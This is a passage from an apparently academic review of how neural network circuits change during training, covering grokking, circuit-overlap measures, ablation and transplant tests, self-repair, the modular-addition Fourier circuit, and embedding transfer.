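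These results make it less likely that the sudden route leads to a special kind of representation, but the two routes may still differ along the way. In modular addition, the frequency features sharpened while test accuracy was flat, as Chou and colleagues would expect. In the Ising task, however, the network's representation of energy did not improve until generalization began, and most of the earlier change was a general shrinking of the weights. Gradual hidden progress is therefore not a universal feature of grokking, unless the Ising network was making progress that these measures did not detect.

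### Where the encoder ends

All the results from Chou and colleagues depend on dividing the network at its last layer, and they leave earlier divisions to future work. Where the network is divided can change the conclusion. In the exclusive-or network, when h₁ and h₂ become u₁ and u₂, the last hidden layer changes and the output weights do not, so dividing there attributes the whole change to the representation. If we instead treat the inputs x₁ and x₂ as the representation, everything after them is readout, and the same restructuring looks like a better use of unchanged features.

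The permutation perceptron, which Chou and colleagues use as their main illustration, has a more practical version of this problem. Its relu units produce responses h, a linear layer V turns these into z, and the readout E turns z into the answer. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one:

$$E(Vh) = (EV)h$$

Chou and colleagues measure the representation at z, but h could equally well be called the representation, with EV as its readout. A change in V counts as learning in the encoder if z is the representation, and as learning in the readout if h is. Such a change alone can lower the critical dimension. In the two-cloud example, a linear layer that divides every height by 100 turns the tall clouds into the flat ones and raises accuracy on the 45-degree line from 58% to 98%, although it adds no information. This network also uses the same weights to represent its inputs and to read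 out its answers, so training cannot adjust one without the other.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained a transformer on one step of the Collatz map, which halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Six encoder layers read the digits, and six decoder layers wrote the answer. Once the network was fully trained, she froze its encoder and trained a new decoder on 1,000 numbers. The new decoder reached 96% accuracy on unseen numbers, compared with 27% for a decoder trained on a frozen random encoder and 37% for a whole network trained from scratch. With 50,000 numbers, however, a decoder on the random encoder also got nearly everything right. So whether an encoder lacks something the task needs depends partly on how much the readout can learn.

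A similar problem affects linear probes. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that a probe could perfectly recover the remainder of the input divided by 16 from both an untrained encoder and the raw digits. The first digit of the answer was a better test because it depends on several input digits. A probe recovered it with 61% accuracy from the raw digits, 85% from the untrained encoder and over 99% from the trained one. Without the first two figures, a researcher might greatly overestimate what training contributed.

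She also trained new decoders for 1,000 steps each on encoders from different stages of a single run. Accuracy was 30% with the encoder from step 2,000, 60% with the one from step 50,000 and 93% with the one from step 200,000. The original network had started to generalize near step 44,000, so more than half of the encoder's improvement on this test came after the network could already do the task.

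## Reuse and replacement of earlier circuits

Tests on a frozen encoder can show when a network's representation became useful, but not which components made it useful or what those components did before. Researchers therefore trace circuits across training checkpoints to see whether the later ability reuses earlier components. This requires identifying the same component in different checkpoints.

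### When two parts count as the same part

A researcher can match parts by their place in the network, for example by comparing unit 12 of layer 3 before and after a jump. A researcher can also match parts by the inputs they respond to, their direction in activation space, or the effect that removing them has on the network's answers. These criteria can give different matches. In the exclusive-or example, u₁ had the same place as h₁ but responded to different inputs.

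Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found a large disagreement of this kind in two small Pythia language models, with 160 and 410 million weights. They examined seven checkpoints of each model and trained new sparse autoencoders on four layers at each one. Each autoencoder feature has a firing pattern, which is how active it is on each piece of text, and a direction, which is what it adds to the layer's activations when it is active. Stecher and colleagues matched features from consecutive checkpoints if their firing patterns correlated at 0.5 or higher.

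About 50 features in each model stayed matched through most of training. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, these features already fired in patterns similar to their final ones. But their directions were still almost unrelated to their final directions and settled over the rest of training.

Stecher and colleagues then restored the features in the fully trained 160M model to their directions from step 1,000. This raised the model's loss by 0.96 nats, so the correct next word typically got only about 38% of its previous probability. Deleting the features raised the loss by 0.90 nats (95% interval 0.51 to 1.26). In the 410M model, restoring the old directions raised the loss by 0.61 nats and deleting the features raised it by 0.52. The features counted as the same from step 1,000 onward when judged by firing pattern, but restoring their early directions harmed the finished models about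 as much as deleting the features.

The features may have kept their roles even though their directions changed. As in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, the later layers may have adjusted so that each feature still affected the output in the same way. A change of direction in activation space is therefore not enough to show restructuring.

The contrast between stable firing and changing directions may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers selected features whose firing patterns matched, which guaranteed some of the stability. Each checkpoint had its own autoencoders, which may explain part of the difference in direction. In the 160M model, the effect on the loss came from 19 of the 51 features, and many of those 19 respond to unreadable characters or fragments of characters. Deleting the 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while deleting the other 32 barely changed it.

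### One ability, changing heads

Matching by place can fail too, because an ability can move from one component to another. The next examples involve transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their layers contain attention heads, each of which copies information from some positions in the text to others. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "Sultan Köhler" appeared earlier in a text and "Sultan" appears again, the head copies information from "Köhler" and makes it more likely as the next word.

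Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads at ten checkpoints in each of three language models. A head counted as part of the induction circuit if it paid at least 50 times as much attention to the right token as to other positions. All three models had such heads early in training, but the later checkpoints had partly different ones. To measure the change, Xu used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

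$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is 1 if the circuits are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The index between the earliest and final induction circuits was 0.33 in both Pythia 1B and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE, a model related to OLMo.

The Jaccard index can give the same score to a circuit that only gains heads, which is a form of completion, and to one that exchanges them, which is closer to replacement. OLMo started with one induction head and later gained two more, so one of three heads was present at both times, a score of one third. A circuit of two heads that loses one and gains another also scores one third. OLMoE's score was similar to OLMo's, but OLMoE lost heads, including its two strongest, whose attention to the right token fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times.

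Xu also ablated groups of heads that had lost the induction pattern. Some had become attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of content, and the ability no longer depended on them. Others now attended to the previous occurrence of the current token, and the ability still depended on them. Finding that occurrence is one of the steps in induction, so these heads had changed roles but were still part of the circuit. A researcher who checked only for the original attention pattern would have counted them as lost.

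### A new strategy with the same heads

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best candidates for restructuring in a trained network. The network was an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each. Every training example consisted of two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and a third image that the network had to label. One of the first two images always showed the same character as the third. Each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training.

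The network could therefore solve the task by in-context learning, finding the matching character in the example and copying its label, or by recalling the labels from training. To see which it did, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels. Suppose character X was always labeled 24 in training and character Y was always labeled 25. If an example labels X as 25 and Y as 24, and the network must then label X, it will answer 25 if it copies from the example and 24 if it relies on memory.

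In-context learning appeared first and dominated for a while. The network then gradually came to rely on memory, with both strategies present between about 3 million and 20 million examples. It ended with a hybrid strategy, in which it remembered which label belonged to a character but could give that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the example. It was right 98.7% of the time when the correct label stood next to the wrong character, and barely better than chance when the correct label was missing.

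For in-context learning, the network used a standard two-step circuit. Heads in layer 1 attended to the previous position, so the position of each label also carried information about the image before it. Heads in layer 2 then attended from the third image to the label whose image matched it, and copied that label to the output. In the hybrid strategy, the heads in layer 2 still found a matching position and copied its label. But the heads in layer 1 now attended to their own position, so layer 2 had to match on information about the label itself rather than the image before it. Singh and colleagues suspect that layer 1 had learned to turn each label into something like a typical image of its character. That would explain how layer 2 could keep matching as before, but they could not verify it directly.

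They tested this account by combining halves of the network from different checkpoints. In one experiment, they replaced each checkpoint's layer 2 and readout with the final versions. Except early in training, when the network had learned very little, the combined networks behaved almost exactly like the originals. They relied on in-context learning when the originals did and switched to the hybrid strategy when the originals did. The final layer 2 produced almost none of the change, as measured by the recovery score.

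In the other experiment, they combined the input embedding and layer 1 from one checkpoint with the second half of the network from each later checkpoint. The combined network behaved roughly as the original had at the first checkpoint. For instance, if layer 1 came from the period of in-context learning, the network kept using in-context learning even with a much later layer 2. The change of strategy therefore depended on layer 1.

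This fits the definition of restructuring well. The network gained no heads, layer 2 kept doing much the same job, and the heads in layer 1 took on a new role that changed the input to layer 2. Replacing the whole circuit would have left the old layer 2 heads idle. The swaps covered layer 1 as a single block, though, so the evidence that individual heads changed roles comes from their attention patterns. Both strategies solve the training task, so this was not a sudden gain of the kind seen in grokking. The test with new labels showed that the network had lost an ability.

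#### How long a part stays reusable

The two strategies also helped each other. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on examples that only in-context learning could solve, and it made little progress for a long time. In-context learning appeared quickly when they gave such a network the final layer 2 from the original run and kept that layer fixed. However, that layer had once been part of an in-context circuit and might have kept some trace of it.

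They therefore repeated the test with layer 2 from a network trained only on examples suited to the hybrid strategy. This worked only with checkpoints from between about 10 million and 32 million examples. Earlier checkpoints had presumably not learned enough, and later ones had probably become too specialized. A part can therefore keep its position and general function but stop being useful to another circuit.

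The final circuit also had more structure than the task required. A one-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy, but in the two-layer network the strategy depended on both layers. Cutting off layer 1's influence on where layer 2 attended reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, and cutting off its influence on what layer 2 copied reduced accuracy to 59.3% (chance is 50%). The shared use of layer 2 may explain this, since in-context learning needs both layers.

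Singh and colleagues summarize these relations in a small mathematical model. Four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, stand for parts of the network. In-context learning needs a, b and c, and its error is L₁. The hybrid strategy needs d, b and c, and its error is L₂. Training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = (L_1 + \mu)\,L_2 + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

where the last term is a penalty for having both a and d. If μ is greater than zero, only the hybrid strategy can bring the loss to zero. But d is longer than a and takes longer to learn, so in-context learning appears first and then fades, as it did in the transformer.

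In this model, d replaces a, while b and c remain in use. The transformer's change counts as restructuring because the same layer 1 heads implement both a and d. If one counted attention patterns as the parts instead of heads, the change would be partial replacement.

The model also suggests that in-context learning should last if the hybrid strategy has no advantage (μ = 0). Singh and colleagues tried to create this situation by making the matching image in the example identical to the third image, which made the match easier to find. In-context learning then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer trained the same way.

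### From left-to-right models to diffusion models

Larger models have too many components to analyze this way by hand, so researchers use automatic methods to list the connections that matter most for a task and compare the lists from two models. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) does this for two pairs of models with about 7 billion weights each. The first model in each pair is autoregressive, which means it predicts each token from those before it. The second is a diffusion model, which other researchers made by training the first one further. It starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides.

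The comparison covers four tasks:

- Names: completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
- Years: naming a year later than one mentioned in the text.
- Countdown: combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 4, 6 and 8 to make 24.
- Infilling: supplying a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

For each prompt x, Kong and colleagues made an altered prompt x′ in which they had changed the information that determines the answer. Their method gives a connection from component u to component v the score

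$$s_{u \to v} = \bigl(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\bigr)\cdot g_v$$

where a_u is the output of u, and g_v is how strongly the answer responds to the input of v, averaged over inputs between the two prompts. A connection scores highly if it carries different information for the two prompts and that information affects the answer. The researchers kept the 1,000 connections, or edges, with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. They also computed each circuit's average layer, giving more weight to layers with higher scores.

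The table gives their results. The numbers of shared edges follow from the Jaccard index, which is s/(2,000 − s) for two lists of 1,000 edges that have s edges in common.

| Task | Models | Edge overlap | Shared edges | Average layer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5, 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2, 19.8 |
| Years | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7, 14.4 |
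| Years | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3, 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5, 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1, 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7, 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1, 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models kept more of the old computation for names and years, which need only the preceding text, and reorganized more for Countdown and infilling, which depend on the whole sequence. The depth results fit this conclusion in both pairs. An ablation also supports the importance of the shared edges for names. Removing them reduced accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at 92%.

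The overlap scores fit less well, because Qwen2.5 and Dream share more edges on infilling than on names even though the average layer moves much further on infilling. Both results can be right, since overlap counts every edge equally. A model can keep many of its old edges while most of the influence moves to a few early ones.

The size of that move is uncertain, however. In a separate check, Kong and colleagues had Dream fill the gap in two steps and in four, and the average layer was about 10.6 both times. The main analysis used three steps and got 3.8, a difference that the number of steps is unlikely to explain. If 10.6 is more accurate, the shift for infilling is smaller than the one for years, and the division between the two kinds of task is much weaker in this pair.

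Counting components instead of edges also makes the division less clear, because the circuit for names is then hardly better preserved than the one for Countdown. Among the 100 most influential components, the Qwen2.5 and Dream circuits share about 19 for names and 17 for Countdown.

The comparison is also limited as an explanation of Dream's gain in ability. Dream solved 48% of the Countdown problems and Qwen2.5 solved 24%, but the researchers analyzed only problems that both models solved, so that they could compare successful computations. This left out the nearly 700 problems, out of 2,500, that Dream could solve and Qwen2.5 could not. The comparison shows that Dream works differently on problems Qwen2.5 could already solve, but Dream may or may not work the same way on the problems that only it can solve.

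The study also compares the models only before and after the additional training. It does not include checkpoints from the transition, which could distinguish restructuring from replacement.

### Fine-tuning and new facts

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further for a narrower purpose. Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how this affects entity tracking, such as tracking which object is in which box. They found that fine-tuned models used essentially the same circuit as the original model, and that the circuit worked better. This looks most like joint improvement, with no sign that the models had lacked a part or needed a new arrangement.

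In contrast, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that the circuits kept most of their nodes (the components themselves), but many of the edges between them changed. The choice of task may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning brought large gains, whereas the original model in the other study could already track entities. A model that starts with a working circuit may only have to strengthen it.

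Stable nodes with changed edges would be restructuring if the nodes are the parts, since existing parts have new relations to one another. If the edges are the parts, the same result looks like a mixture of completion and replacement. The same problem arose with the exclusive-or network. Here, high node overlap may also be weak evidence about the mechanism for any one task, because different tasks often use the same large components.

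Edges can change quickly even when a model is only learning new facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued training several language models on recent versions of Wikipedia articles. The models' loss on the articles fell steadily, but they kept learning facts about some people and places while forgetting facts about others. In a LLaMA model with a billion weights, they also traced the circuit for completing sentences about countries' current heads of state, keeping the 50,000 highest-scoring edges. Overlap with the original circuit dropped sharply after the first pass through the data and kept falling.

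Mousavi and colleagues interpret this as training repeatedly rewriting the circuit. But when they tested the original set of edges on its own in later checkpoints, it performed best in the last few passes. The old edges were still useful after dropping off the list, so this is not clearly replacement.

The training method gives another reason to doubt that a new edge is a newly built connection. Training adjusted only some of the weights in the attention heads and left the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, unchanged. An edge between two MLP blocks could therefore enter or leave the list only if the signals passing through it, or their effects later in the network, had changed.

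### How much an overlap score can show

Overlap depends on how many edges the researcher keeps. Kong and colleagues repeated their analysis with lists of 50 to 1,000 edges. On Countdown, the overlap between Qwen2.5 and Dream ranged from 0.008 to 0.041, although the shift to earlier layers remained. On the years task, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.43. Overlap scores from studies that keep different numbers of edges, such as 1,000 and 50,000, are therefore not directly comparable.

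The measured overlap also depends on how the prompts are altered. When Kong and colleagues resampled their prompts for the names task, the 95% interval for the overlap between Qwen2.5 and Dream was only 0.17 to 0.21. But when they altered the prompts differently, by exchanging the two names, the overlap for lists of 1,000 edges rose to 0.39. The interval covers variation from the choice of examples but omits the larger uncertainty about how to alter them.

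The method for finding circuits can make an even bigger difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two automatic methods to five language models and six tasks, building circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task in the same model had an average overlap of 0.23. With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

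Ablating another task's circuit damaged performance about as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points for the same method, so the overlap between tasks was not just measurement error. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Many of these components probably do general work that most tasks need. A circuit that overlaps by 0.56 with its counterpart after fine-tuning is no more similar to it than the circuits of two different tasks were to each other in that study.

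Smaller parts are more specific to a task but harder to track across checkpoints. Li and Subramani use "reuse" for overlap across examples of a single task, not across training. They counted a part as belonging to a task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of the examples. When the parts were individual neurons in the MLP blocks, ablating a task's circuit damaged that task far more than ablating another task's circuit did. But these shared neurons made up a median of only 4% of the circuit for a single example, compared with 89% when the parts were whole components. A researcher who compares neurons at two checkpoints may therefore find low overlap simply because the examples differ.

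In their analysis of one model's training, the components were most consistent across examples within the first 32 billion tokens and became less consistent later. If a task's circuit varies more across examples, a list of components that pools all examples may become noisier, and its overlap with an earlier list could fall even if the underlying mechanism hasn't changed.

A small calculation shows how much noise alone can do. Suppose a circuit of 1,000 edges does not change at all between two checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the search finds 800 of the edges and fills the list with 200 irrelevant ones. If the errors are independent, the two lists share about 640 edges, because each real edge has a 0.8 × 0.8 chance of being on both. The overlap is then

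$$J = \frac{640}{2000 - 640} \approx 0.47$$

A researcher who expected a score near 1 might conclude that half of the circuit had changed. Comparing the score with chance does not solve this problem, because nearly any real pair of circuits will share more edges than chance would predict. A 7-billion-weight transformer has roughly a million possible edges of this kind, so two random lists of 1,000 edges would share only about one, while the Countdown circuits share 16.

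A more useful baseline is the overlap between two circuits from the same checkpoint, found with separate sets of prompts. In the example, this overlap would also be about 0.47, correctly suggesting that nothing had changed. A comparison with an equally long stretch of training without a jump also helps, as it does for geometry. Repeating the training run from different random starting weights would show whether similar turnover happens again. The five runs by Mousavi and colleagues do not show this, because they repeated the search for circuits but not the training.

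Even a reliable overlap score only measures which parts two circuits share, not what those parts do. Singh and colleagues' network used heads from the same two layers before and after it changed strategy, so the overlap between the two sets of heads could have been close to 1. When heads are counted as the parts, restructuring and joint improvement both predict high overlap, so a researcher still has to compare the roles of the shared heads.

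## What ablation and transplant experiments can show

Two networks can share most of a circuit and still use it differently. To find out what the shared parts do, researchers have to intervene by removing parts, moving them between checkpoints or holding them fixed during training.

### Four tests

The table lists four possible tests for a researcher who has checkpoints from before and after a jump and has already decided what counts as a part. It also gives the result that each explanation predicts. The entries generalize from the exclusive-or networks, where completion added h₃, restructuring turned h₁ and h₂ into u₁ and u₂, and replacement built u₁ and u₂ as extra units.

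| Test | Completion | Restructuring | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the new part after the jump | The old answers return | There is no new part, and removing a changed one gives neither the old answers nor the new ones | The ability disappears, and the old answers return only if the old mechanism is still connected |
| Supply the new part before the jump | The ability appears at once | One changed part brings little, because the changed parts work only together | The ability appears once the researcher disconnects the old mechanism |
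| Freeze the old parts and continue training | The ability still arrives | The ability does not arrive, or arrives through a different mechanism | A new mechanism can form, but the old one keeps interfering |
| Remove the old parts after the jump | The ability disappears | The ability disappears | The ability survives |

Researchers can give a network a part early by copying in the part's weights, combining layers from different checkpoints, or clamping parts of an induction circuit to their fully trained behavior while the rest of the network trains.

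Freezing h₁ and h₂ can give a misleading result. If the network has a spare unit, training can still solve exclusive-or by turning that unit into h₃, even if the original run restructured h₁ and h₂. Success therefore shows that the old arrangement could have gained the ability through an added part, but the original run may have gained it differently. Failure is weak evidence if the network had no spare unit.

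Removing the old parts is the best way to detect replacement. In the exclusive-or task, h₃ fails without h₁ and h₂, whereas u₁ and u₂ solve it on their own. But this test can't distinguish completion from restructuring, because both leave the old parts in use.

When a researcher freezes parts of a network, joint improvement can look like restructuring. In the five-part example, freezing four parts at p = 0.5 limits the success rate to 0.06, however good the fifth becomes. Freezing four finished parts at 0.98 allows a success rate of up to 0.92. If a network fails to learn with frozen parts, the failure therefore supports restructuring only if the parts also changed roles in the original run.

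### Why a large drop proves little

In the five-part example with every part at 0.98, removing any one part reduces the success rate from 0.90 to zero, whether training built that part at the beginning or at the end. Every part of a conjunction is necessary, so ablation can't show which part came last. The size of the drop can't distinguish completion from restructuring either, because removing h₃ and removing u₁ each reduced the number of correct answers from four to three.

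The behavior that remains after an ablation is more informative. Suppose we could remove single skills from the image networks of Okawa and colleagues, which learned color last. Asked for a small blue triangle, a network without its color part might draw a small red one, and a network without its size part might draw a large blue one. Both pictures are wrong, but only the small red triangle resembles what the network drew before the jump. Even this resemblance would not show whether the earlier network lacked the color part or had one that was disconnected.

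### Backups and unnatural activations

An ablation can also have too small an effect. Suppose the completed exclusive-or network has a later unit that computes

$$h_4 = \mathrm{relu}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - 1)$$

with an output weight of −2. This unit is silent on all four inputs. But if a researcher ablates h₃, then h₄ responds to input 11 and lowers the answer from 2 to the correct 0. The ablation has no visible effect, although h₃ did all the work in the intact network.

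Language models can similarly compensate for ablations, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might therefore encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for individual attention heads, but describes it as imperfect and noisy.

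Compensation can also come from components that aren't backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) considers counterweights, which normally oppose what an earlier component does. For example, suppose a head adds 4 to the score of an answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. If a researcher removes the head, the later component stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 2. The head then seems half as important as it was, although no other component has taken over its job.

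Self-repair can therefore make a new part look unnecessary. It can also make an old part look unnecessary, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the old part was replaced. One precaution is to ablate the part and its suspected backup together. In the example above, removing h₃ and h₄ together restores the old answers.

The opposite problem is that ablation can cause damage that has little to do with the part's function. Ablating h₃ on input 11 produces the hidden responses (1, 1, 0), which no input produces in the intact network. This is harmless if the network only adds up its responses. But if h₄ had an output weight of 5 instead of −2, the ablated network would answer 7, which is neither the old answer nor the new one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural activations. Some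 are harmless, while others activate hidden circuits and give misleading results. Transplants carry the same risk, because a part from a late checkpoint may send signals that the earlier network has never received.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute over how often an intervention succeeds through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Researchers can reduce this risk by replacing activations with values from other real inputs instead of zeros. They can also compare the result with that of an equally large disturbance elsewhere. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports such a comparison for a language model's stated confidence. Replacing activations at one position in the text recovered 24.3% of the effect on stated confidence, while replacing them at the next position recovered none. The replacements were about equally close to normal activations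 at both positions, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the difference.

### The circuit for modular addition

Modular addition is the most thoroughly analyzed example of grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon got those pairs right but generalized to the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

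The finished network treats addition as rotation. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, using the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b). The last step compares this angle with the angle for every possible answer c:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

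This is largest when c is the correct answer, but one circle barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network therefore adds the results from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

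Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in the MLP layer that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

They turned these ablations into two measures that they could apply throughout training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when the output keeps everything else. In the terms of the four tests, restricted loss shows what happens without the old mechanism, and excluded loss shows what happens without the new one. The measures divide training into three phases:

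| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Test performance therefore jumped during cleanup, after most of the circuit had formed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. The Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favors it. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, the networks did not grok this task.

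### Replacement or restructuring

These results mostly support replacement. Excluded loss rose, so the network could no longer rely on a memorized solution. If it had kept using one and added the Fourier circuit to it, removing the circuit should have left the training examples correct. Removing everything but the circuit improved performance, as we would expect if the rest was left over from the old mechanism. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on the same work, explains that noise from the memorized solution hampered the general one until cleanup.

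The jump then comes largely from removing something. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar explanation for two-layer networks, in which weight decay prunes unneeded frequencies and turns a distorted Fourier representation into a clean one. But restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the circuit was still improving while the old solution disappeared.

The network may still have restructured if we count neurons as the parts. Both measures divide the network's output into frequencies, so they do not show which neurons did the memorizing. In the final network, a single frequency described 433 of the 512 MLP neurons well. If many of these neurons had earlier helped to memorize examples, they took on new roles, and the same change counts as restructuring. To find out, a researcher would have to identify the neurons that the memorized solution depended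 on and follow them through training.

The measures are also biased toward the final solution, because Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by looking at the finished network. An earlier mechanism that used other frequencies would count as part of the memorized remainder, even if it partly generalized.

### Transferring an embedding

If grokking is slow because the network has to build suitable features, supplying those features early should shorten the delay. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the embedding, the first layer, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers. A network given the cosines and sines of the input numbers in advance learned the training examples for modular addition and generalized at the same time. With an arbitrary code for each input number, the network generalized only after the usual delay. A general-purpose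 embedding from OpenAI did not remove the delay either, so the features had to suit the task.

Researchers usually don't know the right features beforehand. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network first, used its embedding to initialize a larger one, and then trained all the larger network's layers. This nearly eliminated the delay on modular addition. It also worked when the small network was a plain stack of layers and the large one was an eight-layer transformer, even though the small network's test accuracy was only 30% at the transfer. Training both networks took about a fifth as long as training the transformer from scratch.

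Under completion, the ability should appear as soon as the network has its missing part. The larger network still had to train its other layers, so it lacked more than the embedding. The result supports the weaker conclusion that good features make the rest of the mechanism much quicker to learn.

Xu and colleagues also transferred embeddings from eight stages of the small network's training to the large network. The large network did better when the small one generalized better at the time of transfer, but it approached perfect accuracy with little delay only if the small network had already grokked. The useful features apparently were not fully formed long before the small network grokked.

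#### A case with frozen features

Xu and colleagues also studied a version of exclusive-or in which two inputs of −1 or 1 determine the answer and tens of thousands of others are faint noise. A wide network fit 400 training examples by the fifth pass through the data but began to generalize only around the eightieth. They also trained a network with three hidden units. A solution of this kind needs four units, one for each combination of the two inputs, so the smaller network learned three of the four patterns and could not exceed 75% accuracy.

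They proved that, under certain conditions and with high probability, these three patterns are enough for a larger network to solve the task almost perfectly after a single training step. In the proof, the transferred features and the final readout stay frozen, and only the layer between them learns. The transferred features are the sums that the small network computed before applying relu. If one of these is −x₁ − x₂, a new unit can reverse its sign to detect the missing pattern, x₁ + x₂.

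This is close to a freezing test, and the result fits completion because the old features keep their meaning and new units supply what they lacked. But the new units belong to a different network, so the proof shows what the features allow, but not what the small network would have done with one more unit. The transfer also reduces about 80,000 input numbers to three and so removes most of the noise, which probably explains much of the speedup.

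### Supplying structure for a short time

Howe's extra loss term is another way to supply structure early. It let most runs generalize when it grouped the training examples suitably. The term also made the weights two to three times larger, which might have affected the delay by itself. When Howe reproduced this weight growth without the term, none of the 15 runs generalized, so larger weights alone cannot explain the successful runs.

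In a second paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) replaced the random groups, which a network could only memorize, with groups that were easy to learn but did not suit the task. Two examples were in the same group if their first numbers fell in the same range of ten and their second numbers did too. Only 1 of 15 runs generalized within the limit of 50,000 passes. This result makes it more likely that the kind of feature matters, although several of the failed runs had substantial test accuracy by the end and might have generalized later.

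Imposing the structure temporarily was enough to speed up generalization. Howe used the extra term to group examples by the correct answer for only the first 2,000 passes. All ten runs generalized, typically 2.7 times as fast as without the term. When the term stayed in place throughout, only eight of ten runs generalized, and the typical speedup was 1.25. Applying it from pass 2,000 to pass 4,000 gave a speedup of 2.1, so starting early seems to help.

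A run without the extra term typically took about 20,000 passes to generalize, so even a speedup of 2.7 leaves thousands of passes between the end of the intervention and generalization. The intervention therefore worked more like guidance toward useful features than like a missing part, since the network still had to build the rest.

Howe's second paper also corrects the emphasis of the first. When the overall size of the weights was held at about 45, ordinary training generalized as fast as training with the extra term. Above that size, each increase of 10 slowed ordinary training by a factor of at least 31, but slowed training with the term by a factor of 1.22. A long delay is therefore not simply the time any network needs to find the right features. Smaller weights may let a network find them sooner or use them more easily.

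### An ability that ordinary prompts missed

Some networks may contain the parts of an ability that the usual input fails to activate. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue ones. Some of the five runs produced small blue circles from an ordinary prompt after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did.

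Park and colleagues also tried two interventions at earlier checkpoints. One added or subtracted the direction that represented a concept, such as blue, in the network's activations. The other exaggerated the color in the prompt, for example by asking for an RGB value of (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). Both produced small blue circles in all five runs from about step 6,000, and neither worked much before that.

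Okawa and colleagues' earlier experiment did not show whether the late skill required something new for color or only a connection to an existing representation. In this experiment, the networks could already combine small size with blue about 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts worked. An intervention could create an ability instead of revealing it, but that is less likely here because two different interventions began to work at the same time, and one of them only exaggerates the color given in the prompt.

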